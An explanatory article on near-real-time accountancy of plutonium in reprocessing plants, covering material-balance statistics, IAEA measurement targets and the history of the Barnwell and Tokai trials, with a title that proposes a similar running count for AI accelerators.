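# Near-real-time accounting of nuclear material, and whether AI accelerators could be counted the same way

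## What do nuclear inspectors count, and why is a reprocessing plant hard to count?

Near-real-time accountancy is a way of checking that nobody has removed plutonium from a plant that handles it as a liquid or a powder. The plant's operator draws up a balance of the plutonium every week, ten days or month while the plant keeps running, and inspectors test the series of balances for signs of loss. Engineers developed the method for reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to recover its plutonium and uranium, and Japan built it into its large plant at Rokkasho. A similar running balance might be possible for accelerators, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Its usefulness would depend on what makes plutonium hard to count and whether accelerators share that difficulty.

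Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use technical measures called safeguards to check that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all of its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists three things inspectors try to detect in such a state: diversion of material that the state has declared, undeclared production or processing at a declared site, and undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole. Accountancy mainly serves to detect the first. It covers only material that has been entered in the books, so it would miss a secret plant with its own secret supply.

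Diversion means removing declared material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors who find a shortage need not show what became of the material. A state could take the amount it wants all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small amounts over a balance period (protracted diversion).

### How much plutonium matters, and how soon

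The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. This figure includes what a weapon maker would unavoidably lose in converting and shaping the metal, so it is not the same as a critical mass.

How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form into finished metal components:

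| Material at the moment of diversion | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium nitrate, plutonium oxide, mixed oxide, scrap | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state already has the workshops, has rehearsed with dummy material and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the device. They leave out transport and final assembly.

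The IAEA bases its timeliness goals, the times within which it aims to detect a diversion, on conversion times. These goals are traditionally one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007), a study by US national laboratories, gives the overarching objective for Rokkasho as detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month. A month is rather long compared with the conversion times in the table, since a state that took oxide powder and had everything else ready might finish its components before the next monthly check.

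The IAEA can apply integrated safeguards in a state that has accepted the wider access of an additional protocol, if it has concluded that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. Inspectors may then visit certain facilities less often and check less than under the IAEA's standard criteria, but the significant quantity is the same for every state. The IAEA has since gone further and now writes a separate approach for each state, with targets such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. Those approaches are internal documents, so the public benchmark for a plant that separates plutonium remains 8 kg in one month.

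### Counting objects and measuring liquids

Fuel at an ordinary power reactor comes in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods, and each assembly has an identification number. The operator keeps a list of the assemblies, and inspectors count them, read their numbers and check a random sample with radiation detectors. This is called item accounting, and it lets inspectors postpone much of their work while an item stays intact. For example, if a reactor runs for a year without being opened for new fuel, inspectors rely on the record of what went into the sealed core until the next opening. The count should also match the operator's records exactly. The IAEA treats any difference as a sign of a problem, possibly a clerical mistake, that someone has to investigate.

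Counting alone would miss an item that has been tampered with. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019), a guide for plant designers, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A gross defect is an empty container in place of a full one, a partial defect is an assembly with a few rods removed, and a bias defect is a slight shortfall, such as repeated skimming from a flow would leave. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos training manual, matches large removals from a few items with a simple pass-or-fail test, and small removals from many items with precise measurement of each item in the sample.

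Bulk accounting is for loose material. Workers pour it, mix it, split it and change its chemical form, so inspectors have no fixed object to find again at the next inspection. Ten kilograms of plutonium in one tank today may be six in a second tank and four in a third tomorrow. The only way to confirm that is to measure every tank, and each measurement has some error.

### The path of plutonium through the plant

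Rokkasho is a bulk plant on a large scale, designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Fuel from an ordinary reactor is typically about 1% plutonium. Durst and colleagues describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Shearing.** Spent fuel waits in a pond until a machine in a shielded cell cuts it into short pieces.
2. **Dissolving.** Hot nitric acid dissolves the fuel out of its metal cladding. The leftover pieces of cladding, called hulls, go to waste and take some nuclear material with them, in the past as much as 0.1% of throughput.
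3. **Input measurement.** A centrifuge removes undissolved solids, and the solution passes to the input accountancy tank. There the operator measures the volume and takes samples for the concentration. Volume times concentration gives the first accurate figure for the plutonium.
4. **Separation.** The solution flows against an organic solvent moving in the opposite direction. Uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent and leave the fission products behind, and repeated cycles then part the plutonium from the uranium.
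5. **Concentration.** Evaporators thicken the purified plutonium nitrate, and the operator measures volume and concentration again in an output tank.
6. **Conversion.** The plant mixes the plutonium nitrate with uranium nitrate and heats the mixture to a mixed-oxide powder, about half of it plutonium, which goes into containers for storage.

Before the input tank, nobody has measured the plutonium. Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015), in *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, explain that the figure for incoming fuel can only come from the fuel's history in the reactor and from computer codes. The input tank will therefore almost always give a somewhat different number. Accountants record the gap as a shipper-receiver difference, meaning the quantity the sender stated minus the quantity the recipient measured. (In the glossary's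 own example, a drum goes into the books at 100 kg of uranium oxide and the recipient finds 95, a difference of 5 kg.)

Because the starting figure is so weak, inspectors at this end of the plant rely heavily on containment (walls and seals that make secret access difficult) and surveillance (cameras and detectors that record movement). These measures preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If nothing has disturbed the material since it was last verified, the earlier result still holds and inspectors can do less measuring. But containment and surveillance do not improve the original figure. Cipiti and colleagues point out that substitution (replacing the material with an equal mass of something else) would be hard to detect here by weighing, but they also consider spent fuel at this stage an unattractive target.

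At the other end, once the powder is in closed containers, inspectors can again count the plutonium as items. Counting is hard between the shear and the storage can. Much of the plutonium there is in tanks, where sampling works well, but some is inside the separation equipment, spread between two liquids in varying proportions, and can't easily be sampled representatively. Cipiti and colleagues propose using computer models for this part, and argue that an uncertainty of 3–5% is good enough because the equipment holds far less plutonium than the tanks before and after it.

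Holdup, the material that stays behind in pipes, ducts and gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium powder), is the harder part of the inventory to measure because instruments cannot easily reach it. An operator can estimate it from what earlier cleanouts recovered, but Pillay warns that if cleanouts are rare or inconsistent, changes in holdup appear in the accounts as unexplained gains and losses.

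### Why the balance almost never comes to zero

Each balance covers a material balance area, a part of a plant whose boundaries are chosen so that the operator can determine every transfer across them and, when necessary, the whole inventory inside. The IAEA gives an example of a reprocessing plant with four areas: spent fuel and the first mechanical steps, the main chemical process, waste, and finished product. This division keeps the poorly known input figure out of the balance for the chemical process, where both the feed and the product are measured well. A state may also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, so that the accounts can be balanced without revealing what happens inside.

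For each area and each period the operator then works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Shipments here include measured waste as well as product. The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be there, and the closing inventory is the amount the operator measures. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

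Take an invented process area from which nobody has stolen anything. It really did begin with 20.0 kg of plutonium, receive 100.0, send out 98.8 as product and 0.2 as waste, and end with 21.0. Here are the true amounts with two sets of measurements that the operator might plausibly have obtained:

| Kilograms of plutonium | True amount | Measurements A | Measurements B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening inventory | 20.0 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
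| Receipts | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.6 |
| Product shipped | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Waste | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Closing inventory | 21.0 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| **MUF** | **0.0** | **−0.3** | **+0.9** |

The plant seems to have created 300 grams of plutonium in case A and lost 900 grams in case B. MUF would be exactly zero only if all five errors happened to cancel, so the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF from every bulk plant.

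The useful question is whether a given MUF is larger than measurement error would explain, and for that the operator needs σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give it. Suppose the five measurements have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 kg, from top to bottom. Independent errors combine by adding their squares:

σMUF = √(0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04) = √0.70 ≈ 0.84 kg

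So the 0.9 kg in case B is only a little over one standard deviation, nothing remarkable. (Real errors are often not independent. A badly calibrated tank gives a reading that is off in the same direction each time.)

If the operator leaves 0.4 kg of holdup in a pipe out of the closing inventory, MUF rises by 0.4 kg although no plutonium has left the building. If a cleanout recovers the material next year, that year's MUF falls by the same amount. But a theft of 0.4 kg would also have raised the first MUF by 0.4 kg, so inspectors cannot tell theft from uncounted holdup by that figure alone. An error in measuring the closing inventory also affects two balances, because one period's closing figure is the next period's opening figure. A closing figure that is too high lowers the first MUF and raises the second.

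One concealment method in the IAEA glossary is "diversion into MUF", in which a diverter takes material and leaves the shortage to pass as measurement error. A diverter might also hide a loss in the shipper-receiver difference, or falsify the records, for example by understating receipts or overstating waste. Falsified books can balance perfectly, so inspectors have a chance of finding the discrepancy only if they measure some of the same material themselves.

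A large plant is even harder to count because measurement errors tend to be a percentage of the amount measured. In the 1970s, specialists used operating experience to set the expected uncertainty in closing a balance under normal conditions at 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is far more than 8 kg.

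### The yearly inventory

Plutonium is hard to measure in columns and pipes, so the traditional solution is to stop the process once a year and flush it into tanks, where volume measurement and sampling work well. The operator then measures the tanks, lists every container, and closes the balance for the period since the last inventory. All the figures refer to one declared moment, the cut-off time. Inspectors verify the inventory during the stoppage or right after it. Cipiti and colleagues describe this yearly flushout at Rokkasho. At H-Canyon, an American reprocessing facility in South Carolina, the operator drains the material into vessels for an inventory every two months.

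Three parties share responsibility for the result. The operator makes the measurements, keeps the records and calculates MUF and σMUF. A state authority checks the operator's performance, sends the accounting reports to the IAEA and arranges access for its inspectors. The IAEA compares reports with records, takes its own measurements and samples, and assesses the operator's measurement system. Each party is supposed to test MUF against σMUF. The IAEA cannot simply accept a calculation that the operator and the state authority have both approved, because it is checking the state's own promise.

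A yearly balance is meant to show whether 8 kg of plutonium has gone missing over the year, but it does little to detect a loss quickly. If a state removed plutonium the day after an inventory, the next complete balance would be nearly twelve months away, while the state could turn plutonium oxide or nitrate into metal components in one to three weeks. Inspectors therefore also make interim checks, which are monthly at Rokkasho. The operator does not flush out the plant for these checks, so the balance has to include solution and powder wherever they are in the plant, based partly on measurements and partly on estimates.

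## How much plutonium could be missing before a balance shows it?

A balance reveals a loss only if the loss is large compared with σMUF, the spread that measurement error alone would produce. How large it must be depends on the rates of false alarms and missed losses that inspectors will accept.

MUF combines many separate measurements, so its errors roughly follow a bell curve. If nothing is missing, the curve centers on zero, and MUF lands more than 1.645 standard deviations (1.645σ) above zero 5% of the time. Inspectors who accept a 5% false-alarm rate therefore raise the alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645σ.

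Now suppose someone removes an amount L. The curve keeps its width but centers on L. If L happened to equal the alarm level, inspectors would catch the loss only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF below that level as above it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, L has to be another 1.645σ higher:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

This is the detection threshold, which is twice the alarm level. In the small process area of the earlier example, where σMUF was 0.84 kg, the alarm level would be about 1.4 kg and the detection threshold about 2.8 kg.

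The 5% and the 95% are policy choices. An IAEA advisory group proposed figures of this order in the 1970s, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), a critique of safeguards at plants that handle loose material. The IAEA glossary now gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate, which would raise the threshold to 3.97σ. Lyman argues that people have accepted more false alarms in airport security since 2001 and should do the same here. But even if one in five balances with no diversion set off an alarm, the threshold would still be about 2.5σ, only a quarter lower than at 5%.

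### Two estimates for a plant like Rokkasho

In 1990, Lyman recounts, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 3.29 rule to the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Miller used the IAEA's formula, which multiplies 3.29 by the relative uncertainty of the balance and by the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. With an uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, he got a detection threshold of 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

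Miller's figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and a σMUF of about 75 kg. The alarm level would be about 123 kg. If 8 kg disappeared during the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from the balance about a loss of that size. They could lower the alarm level until they caught 95% of 8 kg losses, but then about 94% of years with no loss would also end in an alarm.

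The IAEA knew about the problem and for a time used a relaxed goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could realistically detect. Lyman found no mention of that goal in the IAEA's revised criteria of 1991. Some people saw its removal as a tightening of standards, but he suggests it may also have hidden how poorly accounting performed.

A later estimate is lower. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, assumed a σMUF of 0.3%, or 24 kg, at a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Their paper gives the resulting threshold as "3.3 × 24 kg = 92 kg", but the correct product is about 79 kg. That is still about ten significant quantities, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion that a large plant is unlikely to meet the safeguards goal through accounting alone.

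The gap between 246 kg and 79 kg comes almost entirely from the assumed measurement error. Miller's 1% is the IAEA's general standard for reprocessing plants, set in the 1970s. Lyman took the IAEA's continued use of 1% in 2001 as perhaps the best sign that measurement had hardly improved. This is weak evidence, because the figure would have stayed at 1% whether or not measurement improved. The IAEA has never revised its general standards, according to its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

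### Random and systematic error

The IAEA's target values are a better guide because they cover individual measurements and the agency updates them. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency now reviews the values continuously instead of revising them every ten years. They describe what an ordinary plant laboratory or inspection team should achieve under normal conditions. Each value has a random and a systematic part.

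Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so repeated measurements tend to cancel it. Systematic error, like that of a badly calibrated tank, stays the same over a series of measurements, so averaging them does not help. These are the IAEA targets for the main measurements in a reprocessing plant, each as one standard deviation:

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---:|---:|
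| Volume in an accountancy tank, new large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Volume in an accountancy tank, older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Density in an accountancy tank | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Volume in a process tank, concentrated solution | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Volume in a process tank, dilute solution | 1% | 1% |
| Sampling of dissolved fuel at the input | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Sampling of plutonium nitrate | 0.2% | not yet set |
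| Plutonium content by mass spectrometry, in a shielded cell | 0.2–0.3% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Plutonium content of nitrate by titration | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Plutonium content of process solution by light absorption | 2% | 2% |
| Plutonium content of dilute waste solution | 7% | 7% |

The best tank figures assume a full tank, a well-mixed liquid and a careful calibration at a steady temperature.

To see how these errors build up over a year, suppose that 7,500 kg of plutonium arrives in 300 batches of 25 kg. For each batch the operator measures volume and density, takes a sample and has it analyzed by mass spectrometry. With the best values in the table, the errors for one batch are:

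Random: √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.37%

Systematic: √(0.1² + 0.05² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.30%

The random and systematic errors are nearly the same size for one batch, but the systematic error grows faster over many batches. The random error is about 0.09 kg per batch and grows with the square root of the number of batches, reaching about 1.6 kg over 300 batches. If the systematic error lasts all year, it shifts every batch in the same direction and adds up to 0.30% of 7,500 kg, or about 23 kg.

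The same calculation for the product, analysed by titration, gives about 1 kg of random error and 14 kg of systematic error. If the input and product errors are independent, they combine to about 27 kg, or 0.36% of throughput, which gives a detection threshold of about 88 kg. This leaves out waste, the inventories, and the systematic sampling error for which the IAEA has set no value. The combined error is close to the 0.3% that Burr and colleagues assumed, so their figure looks reasonable for a modern plant that meets the targets. Miller's 1% is probably too pessimistic for such a plant.

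Taking more samples would do little to lower the 88 kg, because nearly all of it comes from systematic error. But if the operator recalibrated every month, and each calibration had an independent error, the year's 27 kg would fall to about 8 kg. In practice some of the error would probably carry over, for example if every calibration used the same reference material.

All of this depends on knowing the size of the errors. An analyst can add up every known source of error in a method, or can compare what operators and inspectors found when they measured the same items. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) explains that the comparison often shows more scatter than the sum predicts. The unexplained part is called "dark uncertainty". The IAEA bases its target values on such comparisons, so the targets should include sources of error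 that nobody has identified. A particular plant may still have larger errors than the targets. If its operator understates σMUF, there will be more alarms than inspectors expect even when no plutonium is missing.

Waste is hard to measure, but it contains much less plutonium. If the hulls carried off 0.1% of the plutonium, that would be 7.5 kg a year, and even a 50% measurement error would be less than 4 kg. Miller was more concerned that plutonium in badly measured waste can add to the discrepancy year after year. Lyman writes that by 2005, better neutron detectors had improved the measurement of pure, well-characterized material but helped little with contaminated or uneven waste.

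### What a shorter period changes

An operator can also lower the threshold by closing the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period. Consider a plant with Miller's throughput of 7,500 kg a year and an error of 1% in the measured flow. Suppose that each opening and closing inventory has an error of 2 kg, and that all these errors are independent. Then:

σMUF = √((1% of throughput)² + 2² + 2²)

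The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a flow error of 0.3%.

| Balance period | Throughput | σMUF | Detection threshold | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Threshold with 0.3% flow error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One year | 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 247 kg | 6% | 75 kg |
| One month | 625 kg | 6.9 kg | 23 kg | 32% | 11 kg |
| Ten days | 205 kg | 3.5 kg | 12 kg | 74% | 10 kg |
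| One week | 144 kg | 3.2 kg | 10 kg | 81% | 9 kg |

Shortening the balance period from a year to a month cuts the threshold to less than a tenth. Shortening it from a month to ten days only halves the threshold, and going from ten days to a week lowers it by about 1 kg. The flow error shrinks with the throughput, but the operator has to measure an opening and a closing inventory however short the period is. These two inventories contribute almost nothing to σMUF in the yearly balance, but account for about two-thirds of its square in the ten-day balance. Even if the period were close to zero, they would leave a σMUF of √8, or 2.8 kg, and a threshold of 9.3 kg, so no choice of period would bring this plant's threshold down to 8 kg.

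Reducing the flow measurement error from 1% to 0.3% lowers the yearly threshold by 172 kg but the ten-day threshold by only about 2 kg. A plant that closes its balance every ten days would gain more from measuring its inventories more accurately.

Some of the inventory error cancels without any effort. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a technical guide to its accounting software, works out the combined error of two successive inventories in the same equipment. For an opening inventory C₀ and a closing inventory C₁, with random error r and systematic error s as fractions of the amount, the square of that error is:

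r²(C₀² + C₁²) + s²(C₁ − C₀)²

The systematic part depends only on the change in the inventory. If a gauge reads 1% high and the tank holds 100 kg at both cut-off times, the two errors cancel in MUF. If the tank holds 60 kg at the second cut-off, 0.4 kg of error remains. An operator can therefore improve the balance by keeping tanks at similar levels whenever it takes an inventory. The errors cancel only if nobody recalibrates the gauge between the two inventories, so a recalibration that helps the yearly flow measurement can make one short balance worse.

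The shorter period makes an abrupt loss easier to detect. Each short balance contains only a small part of a protracted loss, so inspectors have to look for it across the whole series. Frequent balances also let inspectors learn of a problem sooner and search fewer days of records for its cause. Burr and colleagues add that the extra data help the plant refine its estimates of measurement error.

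### Weekly balances without a weekly clean-out

According to Lyman, Miller showed that weekly physical inventories would lower the threshold for detecting an abrupt loss at a large plant to 8 kg. At 7,500 kg a year, about 144 kg of plutonium passes through the plant in a week. An error of 1% in that flow is 1.4 kg, which gives a threshold of 4.7 kg if the inventories are perfect. Each inventory could be off by about 1.4 kg before the threshold reached 8 kg.

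An inventory that good is easiest to get after a clean-out like the one before the yearly inventory. Lyman replied that preparing the plant, cleaning out the equipment, measuring the contents and resolving anomalies takes about a week at a large facility, so a plant that did this every week would have no time left to reprocess fuel. He called weekly physical inventories "utterly impractical" and concluded that near-real-time accountancy has to measure the material in process wherever possible.

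Miller's statistics still hold under Lyman's objection, but the result depends on how well the operator can measure a plant while it is running. Even with perfect flow measurements, the error in each inventory would have to be below about 1.7 kg to bring the threshold down to 8 kg. The IAEA target values suggest this is feasible for some of the material. For concentrated plutonium nitrate in a process tank, the errors in volume, density, sampling and titration combine to about 0.4%, so a single measurement could cover about 400 kg before its error reached 1.7 kg. For dilute solution that the operator analyzes by light absorption, the combined error is about 3%, so the error would reach that limit at about 50 kg.

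Those figures apply only to solution in tanks, not to the contents of separation equipment or gloveboxes. In 2005, Lyman left open whether instruments that measure plutonium in place had become good enough for frequent balances to deliver their full benefit.

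## How did the Tokai plant come to take inventories while running?

The first reprocessing plant that the IAEA inspected, West Valley in New York, worked in short campaigns, and its operator drew up a material balance after each one, so nobody needed an inventory while the plant was running. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how IAEA inspectors stayed nearby for two campaigns beginning in 1969, watched the important measurements and copied the readings.

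By the late 1970s a much larger plant stood at Barnwell, South Carolina. It could take 5 tonnes of spent fuel a day, and its owner, Allied-General Nuclear Services, planned to run it continuously for 200 to 250 days a year. The fuel was about 1% plutonium, so about 50 kg of plutonium would have passed through the plant every day, and inspectors would have had no short campaigns after which to check the total.

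### The trials at Barnwell

Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, began using Barnwell as its test case in 1976. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980) explain the method in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*. They divided the plant on paper into accounting areas much smaller than the usual ones, and planned to measure or estimate the contents of each without stopping the process. To avoid detection, a thief would have to keep each removal within the measurement error of one small area, so they would need many removals to collect a useful amount.

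Barnwell had no plutonium to measure, because a presidential directive of 1977 had suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States. The Los Alamos team therefore used simulated data. One computer program generated the true flows and contents of each area from the plant's design data, and another added random errors to imitate instrument readings. The team concluded that such a system could come close to the IAEA's detection standards. But some of the instruments in the simulation were still under development, so this result depended on assumptions about their errors.

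Experiments with real solutions followed in 1980. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes five "miniruns". In each one, the plant's staff pumped 400–500 kg of uranium, standing in for plutonium, around the plutonium purification equipment in a closed loop for about a week. The plant's existing process-control instruments supplied new data every hour.

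During three of the runs, staff deliberately removed uranium to test whether the accounts would show it. They took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg in turn from a storage tank. The first two removals set off strong alarms, and the analysts estimated them at 6.0 and 3.1 kg, but the other three set off no alarms. In the fourth run, the accounting staff did not know when the removals would come, and they still found both of the slow ones. They also found a third, unplanned loss, which was uranium escaping unmeasured into the waste. The balance showed that material had left the area, but people had to look elsewhere to learn why.

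In the fifth run a flowmeter had problems, so the analysts calculated the flow from the falling level in the tank that fed it. They estimated a slow removal at 24 kg, and the plant's records later showed 21 kg. Cobb and colleagues concluded that an operator should measure important flows in two ways.

The hardest part of the inventory was inside the pulsed columns, tall vessels in which the solution and the solvent flow past each other. Cobb and colleagues estimated a column's contents from the streams around it:

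H = H₁C₁ + H₂C₂ + H₃C₃

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the measured concentrations in the feed, product and waste streams. The team used experiments and engineering models to find H₁, H₂ and H₃, which are constants for that column. To check the estimates, staff drained the columns at the end of two runs and measured what came out. The estimates were off by 5–25% for single columns and by about 10% for all four together.

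*Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP* (Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues, 1982) estimates how large a loss a day of hourly balances would reveal. With a 2.5% false-alarm rate, a loss of 4–18 kg of uranium, depending on the accounting area, would have a 50% chance of detection. For a 95% chance, the loss would have to be about 1.8 times as large, or roughly 7–33 kg. The instruments at Barnwell had not been chosen for accounting, so better ones might have lowered these figures. The plant closed in 1983, and the method was never tried there with plutonium.

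### TASTEX and the tests at Tokai

Japan's Tokai plant, on the coast northeast of Tokyo, separated plutonium from around 100 tonnes of fuel a year. It started up in 1977 under the state-owned Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC). In February 1978, Japan, the United States, France and the IAEA began the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Exercise (TASTEX) there. According to *PNC activities in international safeguards cooperation*, the exercise had 13 tasks and ended in May 1981.

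Several tasks dealt with individual measurements. *Demonstration of an automated electromanometer for measurement of solution in accountability vessels* describes how American engineers fitted electromanometers, which are electronic pressure gauges, to the input tank and the plutonium product tank. Ehinger and Johnson write that these measured volume much more accurately than the water-filled gauges of the time. Other teams tried using X-ray absorption to measure plutonium concentration, and drying samples onto resin beads so that inspectors could send them to distant IAEA laboratories.

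Another task was to find out whether Tokai could keep a running balance. Lovett published the feasibility study, *Application of the Basic Concepts of Dynamic Materials Accountancy*, in 1980. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* (1981), Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues, who came from PNC, the IAEA and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute (JAERI), report the study's first conclusion, that the scheme would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and timeliness. They then ran field tests, worked out how inspectors could verify the figures, and extended the scheme to the plant's stores of spent fuel and product.

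Tokai's small size makes this conclusion believable. Reprocessing 100 tonnes of fuel a year, the plant would handle about 1,000 kg of plutonium, or 83 kg in an average month. If the measured flow has an error of 1% and each inventory an error of 1 kg, σMUF for the month is about 1.6 kg and the detection threshold about 5.4 kg, below the significant quantity of 8 kg. In a month at the plant's full capacity of 0.7 tonnes a day, the threshold would be slightly over 8 kg. A balance closed once a year would have a threshold of more than 30 kg. Monthly balances could therefore roughly meet the IAEA's goal at Tokai, but with the same errors they would not meet it at a plant the size of Rokkasho.

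Meanwhile, specialists from Japan, the United States and West Germany, with IAEA staff, tested the idea on an imaginary plant ten times Tokai's size. Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, describes a design with 555 kg of plutonium in process, about 525 kg of it in some 25 tanks and the other 30 kg in columns, evaporators and similar equipment. The workshop proposed to measure only the tanks and to treat the rest as constant, or as varying by no more than 10%. Its simulations showed that running balances would reveal smaller losses, and sooner, than conventional accounting.

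This simplification saves a lot of work, but it is also the scheme's weak point. A 10% change in 30 kg would add a 3 kg error to the balance, a large part of a significant quantity. In *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*, Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983) warned that plutonium in the solvent extraction system could make the method less sensitive because nobody could measure it directly. Gupta called for demonstrations in working plants.

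JAERI and PNC held a full-scale field test at Tokai from September to December 1985. *An NRTA data processing system* describes the computer system JAERI built to process the series of balances on site. JAERI judged that the system would supply enough information under real plant conditions, and then improved its hardware and software. This result supported the method's practicality but did not show how often the method would catch a real loss.

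### One monthly inventory

In routine use, Tokai's operator took an interim inventory every month while solution kept flowing. The operator first had to choose a single cut-off time for all the readings. If someone reads tank A at noon, and 2 kg of plutonium then moves from tank A to tank B before anyone reads tank B, the 2 kg is counted twice and distorts two months' balances.

The operator also had to pick a moment when as much of the plutonium as possible was in calibrated tanks. Take an invented plant with 60 kg in process, where the total in tanks has an error of 0.5% and the estimate for everything else has an error of 20%:

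| Plutonium in tanks | Plutonium in other equipment | Error of the inventory |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 57 kg | 3 kg | 0.7 kg |
| 50 kg | 10 kg | 2.0 kg |

Waiting until another 7 kg has reached the tanks cuts the error to a third, without any new instrument. Ehinger and Johnson report that this is why Tokai needed operating rules for declaring the cut-off time.

At the cut-off time, the operator recorded the level and density of the solution in each tank. The instruments blow air slowly through tubes that dip into the liquid, and the pressure needed to push out the bubbles depends on the liquid's depth and density. Comparing the pressures in two tubes that end at different depths gives the density, which is then used to calculate the level. A calibration curve, made earlier by adding known amounts of liquid to the tank, converts the level to a volume.

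Staff then had to mix the solution, draw a sample and send it to the laboratory to have its plutonium concentration measured. Participants in the workshop that Gupta reported on wanted all of this to take less time than the solution spent in the tank, typically 8–24 hours, so that an inspector could still check the same liquid.

The operator then had to estimate the plutonium that nobody could measure directly, in pipes, pumps, sampling pots, separators and evaporators. The operator could calculate it from flow rates and the equipment's design, or infer it from a neighboring tank. For example, if a tank held 4 grams of plutonium per litre, a full 50-litre pipe leading out of it would go into the inventory as 200 grams. An evaporator holds different amounts during startup and steady operation, so the operator needed separate estimates for different operating conditions.

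Once the inventory was complete, the operator could calculate the month's MUF. Inspectors had a set time to verify the declared inventory, but some of the solution had moved since the cut-off. A monitoring system continuously recorded tank levels and densities, so if a tank had emptied before an inspector reached it, the inspector could check when the solution had left and which tank had filled at the same time.

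### What went wrong, and the improvement plan

Ehinger and Johnson say a major problem is the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors. For example, if the true σMUF is 1.5 kg, an alarm level of 1.645σ is about 2.5 kg. But if the operator's figures give a σMUF of 3 kg, the alarm level rises to 4.9 kg, and a loss of 4 kg will probably pass without an alarm.

Inspectors also found the software hard to use, and its results regularly needed interpretation and follow-up. The early displays of tank data were simple graphs, so noticing something odd depended heavily on whether the inspector on duty had seen enough normal operation.

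The plant's age slowed the work. Its original instruments could not send data to a computer, so engineers had to replace them as better ones became available. Adding data cables to the finished building was almost impossible. Because the plant was only partly digital, data did not flow directly to the operator's accounting office, and inspectors received their copies on diskettes. The IAEA also wanted equipment that could take samples without an inspector present, but a suitable system for Tokai would have been too intrusive and expensive.

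The IAEA's improvement plan for Tokai began in 1987 and ran for about ten years. It started with 28 needs, some left over from TASTEX, and in 1995 the IAEA combined those that remained into 11 tasks. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which later took over the plant, counts ten items in four fields (JAEA, 2007), perhaps because it grouped them differently. The changes included tamper detection on the system that monitored the important plutonium tanks, and regular checks of the plant against its declared design.

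According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plan showed how poorly the IAEA had understood the plant's operations. The builders had not made safeguards a priority, and the IAEA had little or no say in the early design. Even with better instruments, the IAEA still needed inspectors on site. It kept one on each of three shifts whenever the plant was operating and sent more for the monthly inventory.

### When routine use began

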